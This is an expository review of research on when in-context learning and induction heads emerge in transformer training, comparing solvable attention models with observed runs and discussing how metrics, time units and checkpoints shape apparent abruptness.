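# Do solvable models of attention predict when in-context learning emerges in real language models?

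## What does it mean for in-context learning to emerge during training?

In-context learning is a language model's ability to use information in its prompt to predict better while its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed. For example, a model can read an invented word in a prompt and then use it correctly. Models lack this ability when training starts. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues found in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that in many transformers, the dominant design for language models, it stays weak for a while and then improves sharply within a short stretch of training. Theorists have since studied simplified attention models whose training they can follow with equations, and some of these models yield a formula for how long training runs before the sharp improvement. Comparing such a formula with a real training run requires care about what "in-context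 learning", "emerge" and "when" mean.

### Next-token prediction and attention

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The fragment "The cat sat. The cat" has six tokens if each word and the full stop count as one. Suppose the next token is "sat". If the model gives it a probability of 0.25, the loss on that token is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.9, the loss is only 0.11. Training makes a long series of small changes to the model's weights, each meant to lower the average loss on a fresh sample of text.

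A transformer represents each position in the text as a vector, a list of numbers that at first encodes only the token there and, in some designs, its position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, describes the standard layer as a set of attention heads followed by a small network that transforms each position separately. The heads and the network each add their output to the existing vector, so later layers can use the results of earlier ones. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

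Attention heads are the part that moves information between positions. At each position a head multiplies the vector by three matrices and obtains a query, a key and a value. The query works like a search term, the key like a label to compare with it, and the value is the content that travels if the two match. For position $t$, the head takes the dot product of its query with the key of every position $j$ up to and including $t$, and divides by a constant to get a score $s_{t,j}$. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

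$$\alpha_{t,j} = \frac{\exp(s_{t,j})}{\sum_{i \le t} \exp(s_{t,i})}$$

At the second "cat", the head can attend to six positions. If the score is 4 for "sat" and 0 for the other five, the weight on "sat" is 54.6/59.6, or about 0.92, and each of the others gets about 0.017. The head averages the values with these weights, multiplies the result by one more matrix and adds that to the vector at the second "cat".

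### Learning from the context and learning in the weights

A model can predict "sat" after "cat" in two ways. With in-weight learning, the weights store which words tend to follow "cat" across the training text, so the model can make the prediction without an example in the prompt. The model can also use the fact that "sat" followed "cat" earlier in the prompt. In ordinary text, both methods often give the same answer, so a correct prediction isn't enough to tell which one the model used.

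In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) tested in-context learning and in-weight learning separately. They trained transformers on sequences of eight pairs, each an image of a handwritten character and its label, followed by a query image to label. To test in-context learning, they used characters the model had never seen and randomly reassigned the labels 0 and 1 in every sequence, so the model could find the right label only in the context. To test in-weight learning, they kept the training labels but left the query's character out of the context, so the model had to recall the label from its weights. In most of their experiments, the two abilities traded off. In some runs the model relied on the context at first and later shifted toward its weights, so in-context learning can fade after it has emerged.

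Many researchers use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, in which the prompt contains several worked examples of a task. Olsson and colleagues used the term more broadly, so that a model learns in context to the extent that its loss is lower at later positions in the text. This definition does not isolate a specific behavior, but it requires no choice of task, and researchers can measure the drop in loss on ordinary text throughout a training run.

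Chan and colleagues call in-context learning emergent because neither the architecture nor the training objective is designed to produce it. A study of timing needs a narrower sense of the word, one that picks out a point in training. The emergence time is the point at which a chosen measure of the ability leaves its plateau or crosses a threshold, so it is defined only once the measure is specified.

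### The induction circuit

The best understood mechanism for in-context learning completes the pattern A B ... A with B. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, found it by taking apart small transformers that consisted of attention layers only. It takes two heads in different layers. In "The cat sat. The cat", A is "cat" and B is "sat", and the steps are these:

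1. In the first layer, a previous-token head puts most of its attention weight on the position just before the current one. At "sat" it therefore picks up "cat" and adds that information to the vector at "sat". The vector now encodes both "this token is *sat*" and "the token before it was *cat*".
2. In the second layer, an induction head forms its query at the final "cat" from the current token. It forms its keys from what the previous-token head wrote. The key at "sat" therefore encodes "cat", the query matches it, and the attention weight goes to "sat".
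3. The value at "sat" encodes the token "sat" itself. The induction head copies it to the final position and so raises the probability that "sat" comes next.

The second step works because each key encodes the token just before its own position. Together, the two heads form the induction circuit. Because the circuit matches the current token to an earlier copy of it, the same weights work for almost any A and B, including random tokens that were never adjacent in training.

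A single ordinary attention layer has trouble with this. In the first layer, the key at "sat" depends only on "sat" and its position, so it doesn't record that "cat" came before. According to Elhage and colleagues, a one-layer model can learn a large table of "skip-trigrams": if A occurred anywhere earlier and the current token is B, make C more likely. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) prove that the difficulty is real in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. Suppose one person knows a list of secret bits in the sequence and a second person knows which bit to look up. In a one-layer transformer, each head's output is a weighted average, so the first person can compute their share of it alone and send it in a short message. The second person could then run the rest of the transformer and recover any bit. But a message that allows the recovery of any bit must be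 at least as long as the list, so the number of heads, times the vector dimension, times the bits of numerical precision, must grow at least in proportion to the sequence length $S$. In a two-layer transformer, the number of heads and the dimension can stay constant while the precision grows only with the logarithm of $S$.

The usual induction circuit needs two layers, but a modified architecture can manage with one. Olsson and colleagues showed this with a "smeared key" model, which blends each key with the key one position earlier. They also saw signs of a different circuit in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, in which an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and a later head attends to the position after it. This circuit has no previous-token head, which matters for any claim about the order in which the parts form.

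### Two scores

To follow the circuit through training, researchers need numbers that they can compute on any copy of the model. The prefix-matching score applies to a single head. In the version of Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, one takes a random sequence of $n$ tokens, repeats it once, and averages the head's attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed its first occurrence:

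$$\text{prefix-matching score} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} \alpha_{i,\,i-n+1}$$

With $n = 3$, the test sequence might be "lamp river seven lamp river seven". The score is the mean of the attention weights from position 4 to 2, from 5 to 3 and from 6 to 4. If those weights are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the score is 0.8. A head that spread its attention evenly would score 0.21 on this sequence, but only about 0.014 at $n = 50$, the value that Aoyama and colleagues normally use. Using random tokens matters because the model cannot rely on stored associations to predict them.

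The prefix-matching score measures only where a head attends. Olsson and colleagues also require an induction head to copy, meaning that its output raises the probability of the token it attends to. The two properties usually occur together, but in their models with more than 16 layers, they found a few heads with high prefix-matching scores that lowered that probability instead.

The in-context learning score describes the whole model on ordinary text. Olsson and colleagues define it as the average loss on the 500th token of a passage minus the average loss on the 50th, so a more negative score means more use of context. One passage of their paper subtracts in the opposite order. If the model's loss is 3.0 nats at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, the score is −0.4, and the model gives the later token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the earlier one, on a geometric average. Since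 the score is a difference, it can stay the same while the model improves. A model whose losses fall from 4.0 and 3.6 to 3.0 and 2.6 predicts much better at both positions, but its score is still −0.4.

Different measures can place the emergence of in-context learning at different points in the same training run. Aoyama and colleagues found that the prefix-matching score rose slightly earlier than the model's accuracy at completing repeated random sequences. Accuracy counts only the model's top guess, so it doesn't change when the correct token rises from last place to second.

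### Clocks and checkpoints

Training time has more than one unit. An update is one change to the weights. For each update the model processes a batch of $B$ sequences, each $C$ tokens long, so that

$$\text{tokens} = \text{updates} \times B \times C.$$

The choice of unit can reverse a comparison between runs. Suppose $C$ is 1,024 in two runs, and induction heads form after 8,000 updates with $B = 16$ and after 4,000 updates with $B = 128$. The run with the larger batch takes half as many updates but four times as many tokens, about 524 million against 131 million.

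Researchers usually study a training run through checkpoints, copies of the weights saved along the way, and the spacing of these checkpoints limits how precisely they can date an event. Olsson and colleagues saved 200 evenly spaced checkpoints over about 10 billion tokens for their small models, but had at most 15 for their larger ones. Those were spaced mainly by doubling, so they can place an event only within a factor of two. Public models may allow even less precision. Aoyama and colleagues point out that the first regular checkpoint of OLMo, an open family of language models, comes after 4 billion tokens, when the induction heads have probably already formed. In their own runs, they fitted a curve of straight segments to the prefix-matching score and took the first bend as the emergence time, which makes the date less dependent on any one checkpoint.

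### The vocabulary of the theory

Theorists simplify the process of training before they try to solve it. Plain gradient descent replaces the weights $\theta$ with $\theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$ at each update. Here $L$ is the loss, its gradient $\nabla L$ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. As $\eta$ shrinks, the steps merge into a smooth path that obeys a differential equation:

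$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\nabla L(\theta)$$

This is gradient flow, in which time $t$ is roughly the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate, so 10,000 steps at a rate of 0.001 amount to $t = 10$. Theorists often also replace the loss on a batch with the population loss, the average over the whole data distribution. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) does both, and obtains the population loss by letting the number of training prompts go to infinity. That removes both sampling noise and the batch size $B$ from the equations, so such a theory cannot account for an effect of batch size without a further assumption.

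A plateau is a stretch of training in which the loss barely falls. One common explanation is a saddle point, a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction. Near a saddle point the gradient is tiny, so the weights hardly move. The function $L(a,b) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-ab)^2$ has one at $a = b = 0$, where the loss is 0.5. Changing only one weight from there keeps the product at zero and the loss at 0.5, but raising both to 0.5 lowers the loss to about 0.28. The two heads of the induction circuit would be in the same position if neither helped without the other. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) describes attention trained from small initial weights as staying near a saddle point for a long time and then leaving it abruptly.

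However, a plateau in a training curve does not prove that the model is near a saddle point on the loss surface. In a language model, the total loss may also keep falling as the model learns word frequencies, so that the plateau appears only in a measure specific to the use of context.

### Four predictions

A theory of emergence can make four predictions, and it can be right about some of them and wrong about others.

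A solvable model can predict that in-context learning emerges abruptly, meaning that the improvement takes much less time than the wait before it. This is the easiest prediction to get right and the least informative, because different mechanisms can produce a curve of that shape. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many attention heads improved gradually, but their combined effect still looked like a jump.

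It is harder to predict the emergence time itself, as a number of updates or tokens. The formula may use only quantities known before the run, such as the learning rate, the size of the initial weights and the statistics of the data, and an error in any of these affects the predicted time. If the theory uses gradient-flow time, the prediction must also be converted into updates for the optimizer used in the real run.

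The mechanism alone does not determine the order in which its parts form. An induction head has nothing to match on until a previous-token head has written its output. Yet if a previous-token head served only the induction circuit, training would do little to strengthen it before an induction head could use that output. A theory has to predict either which head forms first or that both form together. Testing this prediction requires closely spaced checkpoints and comparable thresholds for the two heads, but not an agreed unit of time.

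The fourth prediction is how the timing shifts when the data or training settings change. A formula can be off by a factor of ten on the absolute time and still correctly predict the fraction by which doubling the context length shortens it. Aoyama and colleagues fitted such a formula to language models, expressing the number of updates before induction heads form as a product of powers of $B$ and $C$. They estimated the exponents from finished runs, whereas a solvable model that explained the timing would have to produce them from its own equations.

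## What has been observed in trained language models?

Olsson and colleagues based their finding of a sharp improvement on 34 transformers, each trained once. The small ones had one to six layers and came in two versions, one with only attention layers and one that also had MLPs, the usual per-position networks. The six "full-scale" models ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters (weights).

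In every model with more than one layer, the in-context learning score changed abruptly. It lay between 0 and −0.15 nats up to about 2.5 billion tokens, reached roughly −0.4 by about 5 billion, and stayed there for the rest of training. The final value was nearly the same in a two-layer model as in the model with 13 billion parameters. Heads with high prefix-matching scores appeared over the same period. The ordinary one-layer models never developed such heads, and their scores never improved much. These token counts are approximate. In describing their training setup, Olsson and colleagues put the change at 1 to 3 billion tokens for the small models.

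The change is visible in the loss curve, which normally flattens as training goes on but steepened for a while in this window, leaving a bump. The loss averages over all kinds of tokens, so a narrow new skill such as arithmetic would barely affect it, and the change must have involved a large share of the text. To see which tokens were involved, Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions before and after the window on the opening of a *Harry Potter* book. The model got better at predicting the last part of "The Dursleys", a phrase that recurs in the passage. It got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. Copying from earlier text would produce both changes.

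### Six lines of evidence

From these observations, Olsson and colleagues hypothesized that induction heads carry out most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They gave six arguments for this hypothesis and graded each by model size. The table shows their grades for this hypothesis. Some of their grades are higher for the weaker claim that induction heads account for some in-context learning.

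| Argument | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Induction heads and the better score appear together | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| 2. A change in architecture shifts both together | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| 3. Removing induction heads worsens the score | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | No data |
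| 4. Some induction heads also do abstract tasks | – | – | Plausibility only |
| 5. The known mechanism should help in-context learning | Weak, mechanistic | – | – |
| 6. Small and large models develop alike | – | – | Analogy only |

The co-occurrence could have a common cause. The models may learn at this point to combine heads from different layers, which would allow induction heads to form along with other mechanisms that also improve the score. The models were also not fully independent, since all those trained on the same dataset read the same text in the same order. However, Olsson and colleagues saw the same change when they retrained the small models on internet books alone.

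Olsson and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from ablations, in which they removed one head's output and measured the effect on the model's predictions. They did this more than 50,000 times, at checkpoints throughout training. In the small attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all in-context learning from the start of the abrupt change to the end of training. Ablations are harder to interpret in models with MLPs, because removing a head can disturb an MLP that uses its output, even if the head has no meaningful role. They ran no ablations on the full-scale models, where each one takes much more compute.

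The argument for large models is therefore weaker. In the 13-billion-parameter model, one induction head attended to the corresponding words when a sentence appeared in English, French and German. On lines such as "green lizard: 2", where the number stood for the type of pair (here a color and an animal), another head put about 65% of its attention on the correct earlier positions. An induction head can evidently do more than copy literally, perhaps by matching tokens with similar meanings instead of identical ones. But a few examples don't establish how much of a large model's in-context learning works this way.

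### An architecture that moves the date

The second argument matters most for timing, because it rests on an experiment that changed when the heads formed. In the "smeared key" model, each head has one extra trainable number $a$, which sets the blend of each key with the one before it:

$$\tilde{k}_j = \sigma(a)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(a))\,k_{j-1}$$

The function $\sigma$ maps $a$ to a value between 0 and 1. If $\sigma(a)$ is 0.5, the key at "sat" in "The cat sat" is half the key for "sat" and half the key for "cat". A later "cat" can then match this key directly, so the blend replaces the previous-token head.

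If induction heads drive the abrupt improvement, a one-layer model with smeared keys should show it, and a two-layer model with smeared keys might show it sooner than usual. Olsson and colleagues found both effects. This suggests that part of the usual delay before the improvement is the time a model takes to form a previous-token head and connect it to an induction head. However, they tested only one- and two-layer models, with one run each. Every head can also use the smeared keys, so they may speed up other uses of the previous token.

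The same experiment also helps address the possibility that a scheduled change in the training settings caused the jump. Olsson and colleagues report that the window did not appear to match any scheduled change in learning rate, warmup (a gradual rise of the learning rate at the start) or weight decay (a steady pull of the weights toward zero). According to their training details, however, warmup lasted for the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the small models' window of 1 to 3 billion. They reduced weight decay at about 5 billion tokens, after the change in the small models but at the end of the window they give for the models in general. That reduction left a slight kink at the same point in every small model's loss curve.

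The training schedule alone can't explain the results. The ordinary one-layer model followed the same schedule and showed no jump, and the two-layer model with smeared keys jumped earlier than its ordinary counterpart. Warmup could still have affected when the jump occurred without causing it.

### Why the first window was not universal

Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, found that induction heads form over a much wider range of token counts than the few billion suggested by models of very different sizes changing in the same window. They were studying how well a model's predictions match the time people take to read each word. This match improves early in training and later plateaus or gets worse. Earlier research had placed the turning point at about 2 billion tokens, but Aoyama and Wilcox suspected that this number was a coincidence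 and that the turning point followed the formation of specialized attention heads.

The study examined Pythia, a family of open models with unusually early checkpoints, and small GPT-2 models trained with several batch sizes. It defined the emergence time as the first checkpoint at which the prefix-matching score passed a threshold. Emergence came after about 2 billion tokens in Pythia, but after 64 million in a two-layer GPT-2 with a batch size of 4. In three of the four datasets, the turning point in the models' match to reading times shifted along with the emergence time.

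Converting these dates into updates reverses the order.

| Models | Tokens per update | Onset in tokens | Onset in updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small models of Olsson and colleagues | about 1 million | 1–3 billion | about 1,000–3,000 |
| Pythia, in Aoyama and Wilcox | about 2.1 million | about 2 billion | about 1,000 |
| Two-layer GPT-2 with $B = 4$, in Aoyama and Wilcox | 4,096 | 64 million | about 16,000 |

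The GPT-2 model needed about one thirtieth as many tokens as Pythia but about sixteen times as many updates, so neither count is constant across models. Olsson and colleagues could not have seen this because their models shared a training recipe, which is also why their results agreed across model sizes. All their models processed about a million tokens per update at first, and the two largest switched to bigger batches only after 2.15 billion tokens.

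These model families also differ in depth, training text and other settings, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of batch size. Aoyama and Wilcox tested that effect more directly by changing the batch size in their GPT-2 runs, and the onset moved. Aoyama and colleagues later fitted their formula in $B$ and $C$ to this kind of shift. The onset times are also imprecise because the token count doubles between early GPT-2 checkpoints, so an onset recorded at 64 million tokens happened somewhere between 32 and 64 million.

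### Few-shot learning depends largely on other heads

Aoyama and Wilcox also tested whether induction heads affect the in-context learning score by preventing them from forming. While training two-layer GPT-2 models, they penalized attention to the token an induction head would attend to in repeated random sequences. The highest prefix-matching score stayed close to zero throughout training, and the models used context less than an ordinary model does. Together with the ablations, this is good evidence that induction heads improve the score in small models.

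Few-shot learning is a different matter. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identified heads whose outputs carry a compact representation of the task in the prompt, called a function vector. Suppose a prompt lists "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" and the right answer is "Cairo". Copying can't supply that word, since it appears nowhere in the prompt. To score a head, researchers proceed in three steps:

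1. They run many correct prompts for the task and average the head's output.
2. They shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer shows the task.
3. They insert the averaged output into the head and measure how much more strongly the model predicts the right answer.

A function vector head is an attention head that scores high on this test. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* reports that induction heads play a role in function vectors in the open model GPT-J, but that several other important heads do not behave as induction heads on repeated random tokens.

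In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function vector score did not overlap in seven models, and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. The two scores were still correlated. In most models, function vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile by induction score, and induction heads ranked about as high by function vector score.

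This correlation can make an ablation study misleading, because removing induction heads may also remove heads that carry function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed induction heads while sparing the top function vector heads, and then removed function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads. They removed between 1% and 20% of all heads, replacing each removed head's output with its average, and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt.

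In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy only about as much as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads lowered it substantially, and the gap grew with model size. In the smallest model, removing either kind had a similar effect. However, removing induction heads worsened the in-context learning score more than removing function vector heads did in models with more than 345 million parameters, though this difference shrank as models grew.

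The comparison is somewhat uneven because researchers select function vector heads by their effect on few-shot tasks, but select induction heads only by where they attend in random text. Yin and Steinhardt used separate tasks for selection and testing, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. In support of induction heads, *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) cites an experiment by Crosbie and Shutova in which removing a small fraction of these heads cut the gains from examples by up to about 32% on abstract pattern tasks. Yin and Steinhardt saw a similar effect until they spared the function vector heads, and they attribute it to heads that act as both types. How much induction appears to contribute to few-shot learning therefore depends partly on how one classifies those heads.

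The broad division has held up in newer models. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compared a standard model with one that gains layers during training and one that reuses its layers. In all three, removing function vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads hurt the in-context learning score more. The two nonstandard models relied more on induction heads for both measures than the standard model did, so the balance between the two kinds of head depends on the architecture.

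### How the two kinds of head develop

Yin and Steinhardt tracked induction heads and function vector heads through eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around update 1,000 of 143,000, and their scores rose sharply. Function vector heads appeared at around update 16,000, or roughly 34 billion tokens, and strengthened gradually until the end of training. Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the same time as the induction heads appeared, then kept rising slowly. Function vector heads can explain the later gains in accuracy better than the early ones.

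Yin and Steinhardt found that many of the heads that ended training as function vector heads had high induction scores earlier, and they found no head that changed in the other direction. They conjecture that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function vector mechanism. They also consider that these heads may combine induction with something else, and that their induction scores fall as their attention spreads over more uses. Observing the heads can't show whether function vector heads need the early induction stage.

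Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by weakening the incentive to copy. They trained a billion-parameter model with Pythia's recipe but ignored the loss on any token that completed a pair already present in the context, which excluded about 32% of tokens. After 5,000 updates, the model continued repeated random sequences correctly 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for ordinary training. A control that ignored the loss on the same number of randomly chosen tokens reached 93.5%, so computing the loss on fewer tokens did not by itself cause the drop.

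The modified model still developed few-shot learning. Şahin and colleagues tested it on 34 tasks that require a new answer instead of a copy, with five examples per prompt. When they excluded examples that happened to contain the answer, the modified model ended at 22.1% accuracy and the ordinary one at 15.1%, and the ability emerged at similar points in both runs. Without this exclusion, the modified model reached 19.5% and the ordinary one 20.6%. Function vector heads still formed in the modified model, but only one head out of 128 passed a prefix-matching score of 0.8, compared with 12 in the ordinary model, and that head's score took about 1,800 updates to rise. The in-context learning score improved suddenly in the ordinary run but got worse in the modified one.

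This counts against the idea that many induction heads must form suddenly before in-context learning can emerge. It doesn't rule out a smaller role for them, since the modified model could still copy a little. Accuracy was also low on many tasks. The main comparison used one seed, though two runs with other seeds showed similar trends.

A timing theory can therefore hope to predict one abrupt event in these models, the onset of copying through induction heads. The in-context learning score reflects this onset because ordinary text contains so much repetition. Few-shot learning improves more gradually and can develop without the jump, so a formula that correctly predicted when induction heads form would not predict when a model can translate a word from five examples. Some solvable models learn linear regression from example pairs in the prompt, a task that looks like few-shot learning. Using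 them to predict when induction heads form requires the further assumption that the delay before the solvable model learns regression has the same cause as the delay before induction heads form.

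## How much of the suddenness comes from the way it is measured?

A smooth improvement can look like a jump if the metric gives no credit for partial progress. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) about abilities that seemed absent in small models and present in large ones, but it also applies to abilities that seem to appear suddenly during training.

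### All-or-nothing scoring

Suppose a correct answer has $m$ tokens and a model gets each one right with probability $p$. If the errors are independent, the model gets the whole answer right with probability of about $p^m$, while the expected number of wrong tokens is $m(1-p)$. For ten tokens:

| Probability of getting each token right | Exact match on all ten | Expected wrong tokens | Loss per token (nats) |
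|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.006 | 4 | 0.51 |
| 0.7 | 0.028 | 3 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.107 | 2 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 0.349 | 1 | 0.11 |

The number of wrong tokens falls by one at each step, but exact match barely moves at first and then gains 24 percentage points in the last step. A small test makes the change look even more sudden. With 100 questions, a model at $p = 0.5$ would score exactly zero about nine times in ten, so it would seem unable to do the task.

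Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors aren't independent, but GPT-3 models behaved much as the formula predicts. On arithmetic problems with four- or five-digit answers, accuracy rose sharply with model size, while the number of wrong tokens in the same outputs fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the smaller models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under either exact match or a multiple-choice metric that gives credit only if the right option is the most probable.

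To produce a jump on purpose, they also trained transformers of different sizes to label handwritten characters, in a setup inspired by Chan and colleagues. Accuracy on single images improved gradually with size, but the ability seemed to emerge suddenly when they counted a sequence as correct only if every label in it was correct.

Schaeffer and colleagues concluded only that some reported jumps are artifacts, and later work found others that are harder to explain this way. The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* lists tasks, such as modular arithmetic and French–English translation, on which performance jumps even under continuous metrics. It also questions the score Schaeffer and colleagues used to search BIG-Bench for jumps. That score divides the total change in performance by a typical step between models. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fall below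 their cutoff, despite the jump from 20% to 90%.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models trained on addition that differed only in their random seeds. Instead of exact match, which is all-or-nothing, it used a continuous error, the highest loss on any token of the answer. The runs still fell into separate clusters, so exact match alone had not created the divide between successful and failed runs.

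### From model size to training time

The same $p^m$ arithmetic applies to training. If $p$ rises smoothly from one checkpoint to the next, exact match will still seem to rise suddenly late in training. A small test set has the same effect here as it does when comparing model sizes, and widely spaced checkpoints have the same effect as testing only a few model sizes.

Schaeffer and colleagues' evidence for smooth progress doesn't show how the probability of a particular kind of token changes within one training run. They compared finished models, and they assumed smoothness because average loss falls predictably as models grow.

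*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested intermediate checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams. Accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score (a squared error on the probabilities) all began to improve only after training loss fell below a certain level. This is evidence that the choice of metric does not fully explain the suddenness, although the result gives the loss at which improvement begins, not the time. Barez and colleagues likewise conclude that metric choice explains some reported jumps but not all, since sharp transitions also appear in continuous metrics and internal representations within single runs. They consider it an open question which changes in behavior reflect a real change in mechanism.

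A temporary decline is also hard to attribute to the metric, because exact match can turn a steady rise into a step but not into a fall followed by a rise. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that a model that predicts one character at a time produced more incorrect words for a while before it improved. That study did not test in-context learning. But in the models of Olsson and colleagues, predictions of "Potter" after "Mrs" got worse while other predictions improved, which suggests a change in how the models predict and not just a steady gain that the metric distorted.

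### The shape of the in-context learning score

The in-context learning score is the difference between two average losses, and loss changes continuously with the probability of the right token, so thresholding cannot explain the score's jump. The choice of token positions could still affect the curve, because a gain that needs only a short context helps equally at the 50th and 500th tokens and cancels out of the score. Such gains can be large, since Olsson and colleagues found that most of the advantage of large models over small ones forms within the first ten tokens.

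To check that the jump did not depend on these two positions, they plotted how quickly the loss falls with token position at each stage of training. Before the abrupt change, the loss largely stopped falling around the 50th token. Afterward it kept falling well beyond that point, so the change affected a broad range of later positions.

The time axis can also change how abrupt a curve looks. Consider an ability that follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, with $t$ in billions of training tokens:

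$$f(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(t-3)/0.455}}$$

The curve reaches 10% of its final value at 2 billion tokens and 90% at 4 billion. The table shows how much of a plot's width each part would fill.

| Time axis | Before 10% | From 10% to 90% | After 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 0 to 10 billion tokens | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Logarithmic, 10 million to 10 billion | 77% | 10% | 13% |
| Linear, 0 to 300 billion | 0.7% | 0.7% | 98.7% |

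On the short linear axis, the curve rises fairly gradually. On the logarithmic axis, it has a long plateau and a steeper climb, and on the long linear axis, it looks like a nearly vertical line at the left edge.

A logarithmic axis can create a plateau. The curve $t/(t+3)$ rises fastest at the start of training and slows down from then on, so it has no initial plateau. Plotted against the logarithm of $t$, it is a sigmoid with a flat beginning. Olsson and colleagues used a linear axis for their small models but a logarithmic one in most plots of their full-scale models, so the flat beginnings in the logarithmic plots may not be real plateaus.

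### Four measures on one run

Aoyama and colleagues compared four measures on a single run, a GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters trained with $B = 16$ and $C = 128$. All four use repeated random sequences:

- The prefix-matching score measures where a head attends.
- Logit attribution measures how strongly a head's output directly raises the logit of the right token, compared with other tokens in the sequence. A logit is the number a model gives a token before softmax turns it into a probability.
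- Mean rank is the right token's average place when the model orders its whole vocabulary from most to least probable.
- Accuracy is how often the right token comes first.

The first three changed abruptly at about the same time, and accuracy followed slightly later. The right token can climb from rank 50,257 to rank 2 without raising accuracy, so the delay doesn't require a second change inside the model. It's unclear from this run which of the other three changed first, because their timing formula predicts an onset at about 21 million tokens for these settings, and checkpoints in that range were 10 million tokens apart.

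Accuracy was more misleading in another run, with $B = 512$. Judged by accuracy, the model seemed to have failed to learn to complete repeated sequences, but the mean rank of the right token improved abruptly. The model had learned to favor the right token, though it usually didn't rank it first. Every run ended at a billion tokens, so this model made only about 1,900 updates.

The choice of measure also affects the relationship between batch size and onset that a theory of timing has to explain. In fits by Aoyama and colleagues, doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates before onset by about 23% if prefix matching defines the onset, but by about 34% if accuracy does.

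Continuous measures can also distort progress. Mean rank emphasizes early progress, so a fall from 25,000 to 250 looks dramatic even if the right token is still very unlikely. The prefix-matching score averages attention weights, which a softmax produces. Suppose a head can attend to 75 positions and gives all but the right one an attention score of 0. As the right position's attention score rises steadily through 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, its attention weight goes from 0.01 to 0.09, 0.42, 0.84 and 0.98, which is an S-shaped curve. This change in attention weight is real, and it determines how much information the head moves, but a sharp rise in the prefix-matching score does not prove that the model's parameters changed sharply.

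Thresholds are useful for dating when an ability emerges, but a precise date is not evidence that it emerged abruptly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the simplest example, a score that grows steadily with the logarithm of scale but appears to jump from 0 to 1 if one reports only whether it exceeds a cutoff. We learn when the score reached the cutoff, but not how fast it was rising. The same caution applies to the segmented lines that Aoyama and colleagues fitted, since the fit would also place a bend on a gradual curve.

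### Jumps that averages hide

Averaging has the opposite effect from thresholding, because it can conceal real jumps. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that models learn many separate skills, each of which is either present or absent. Suppose the $k$th most common skill is useful on a fraction of examples proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, and a model needs a number of updates inversely proportional to that fraction to learn it. After $u$ updates the model has learned about $n \propto u^{1/(\alpha+1)}$ skills. The loss that remains comes from the rarer skills and falls smoothly:

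$$L - L_\infty \propto n^{-\alpha} \propto u^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$$

Here $L_\infty$ is the loss after the model has learned every skill. Michaud and colleagues tested this idea by training small networks on 500 puzzles. In each puzzle, the network had to determine whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. The loss on each puzzle stayed flat and then dropped. Because the drops came at different times, the average loss fell smoothly, roughly as the formula predicts.

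The pattern is less clear in language models. In the Pythia models, Michaud and colleagues found some tokens whose loss dropped at one model size, but most improved at several sizes. They suggest that most tokens depend on more than one skill. If each token depended on a single skill, losses on individual tokens would split into two groups, but they did not. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) adds that the skill-based model predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls over training. Average loss can fall smoothly even when it combines many sudden drops, but a smooth curve is not evidence that those drops occurred.

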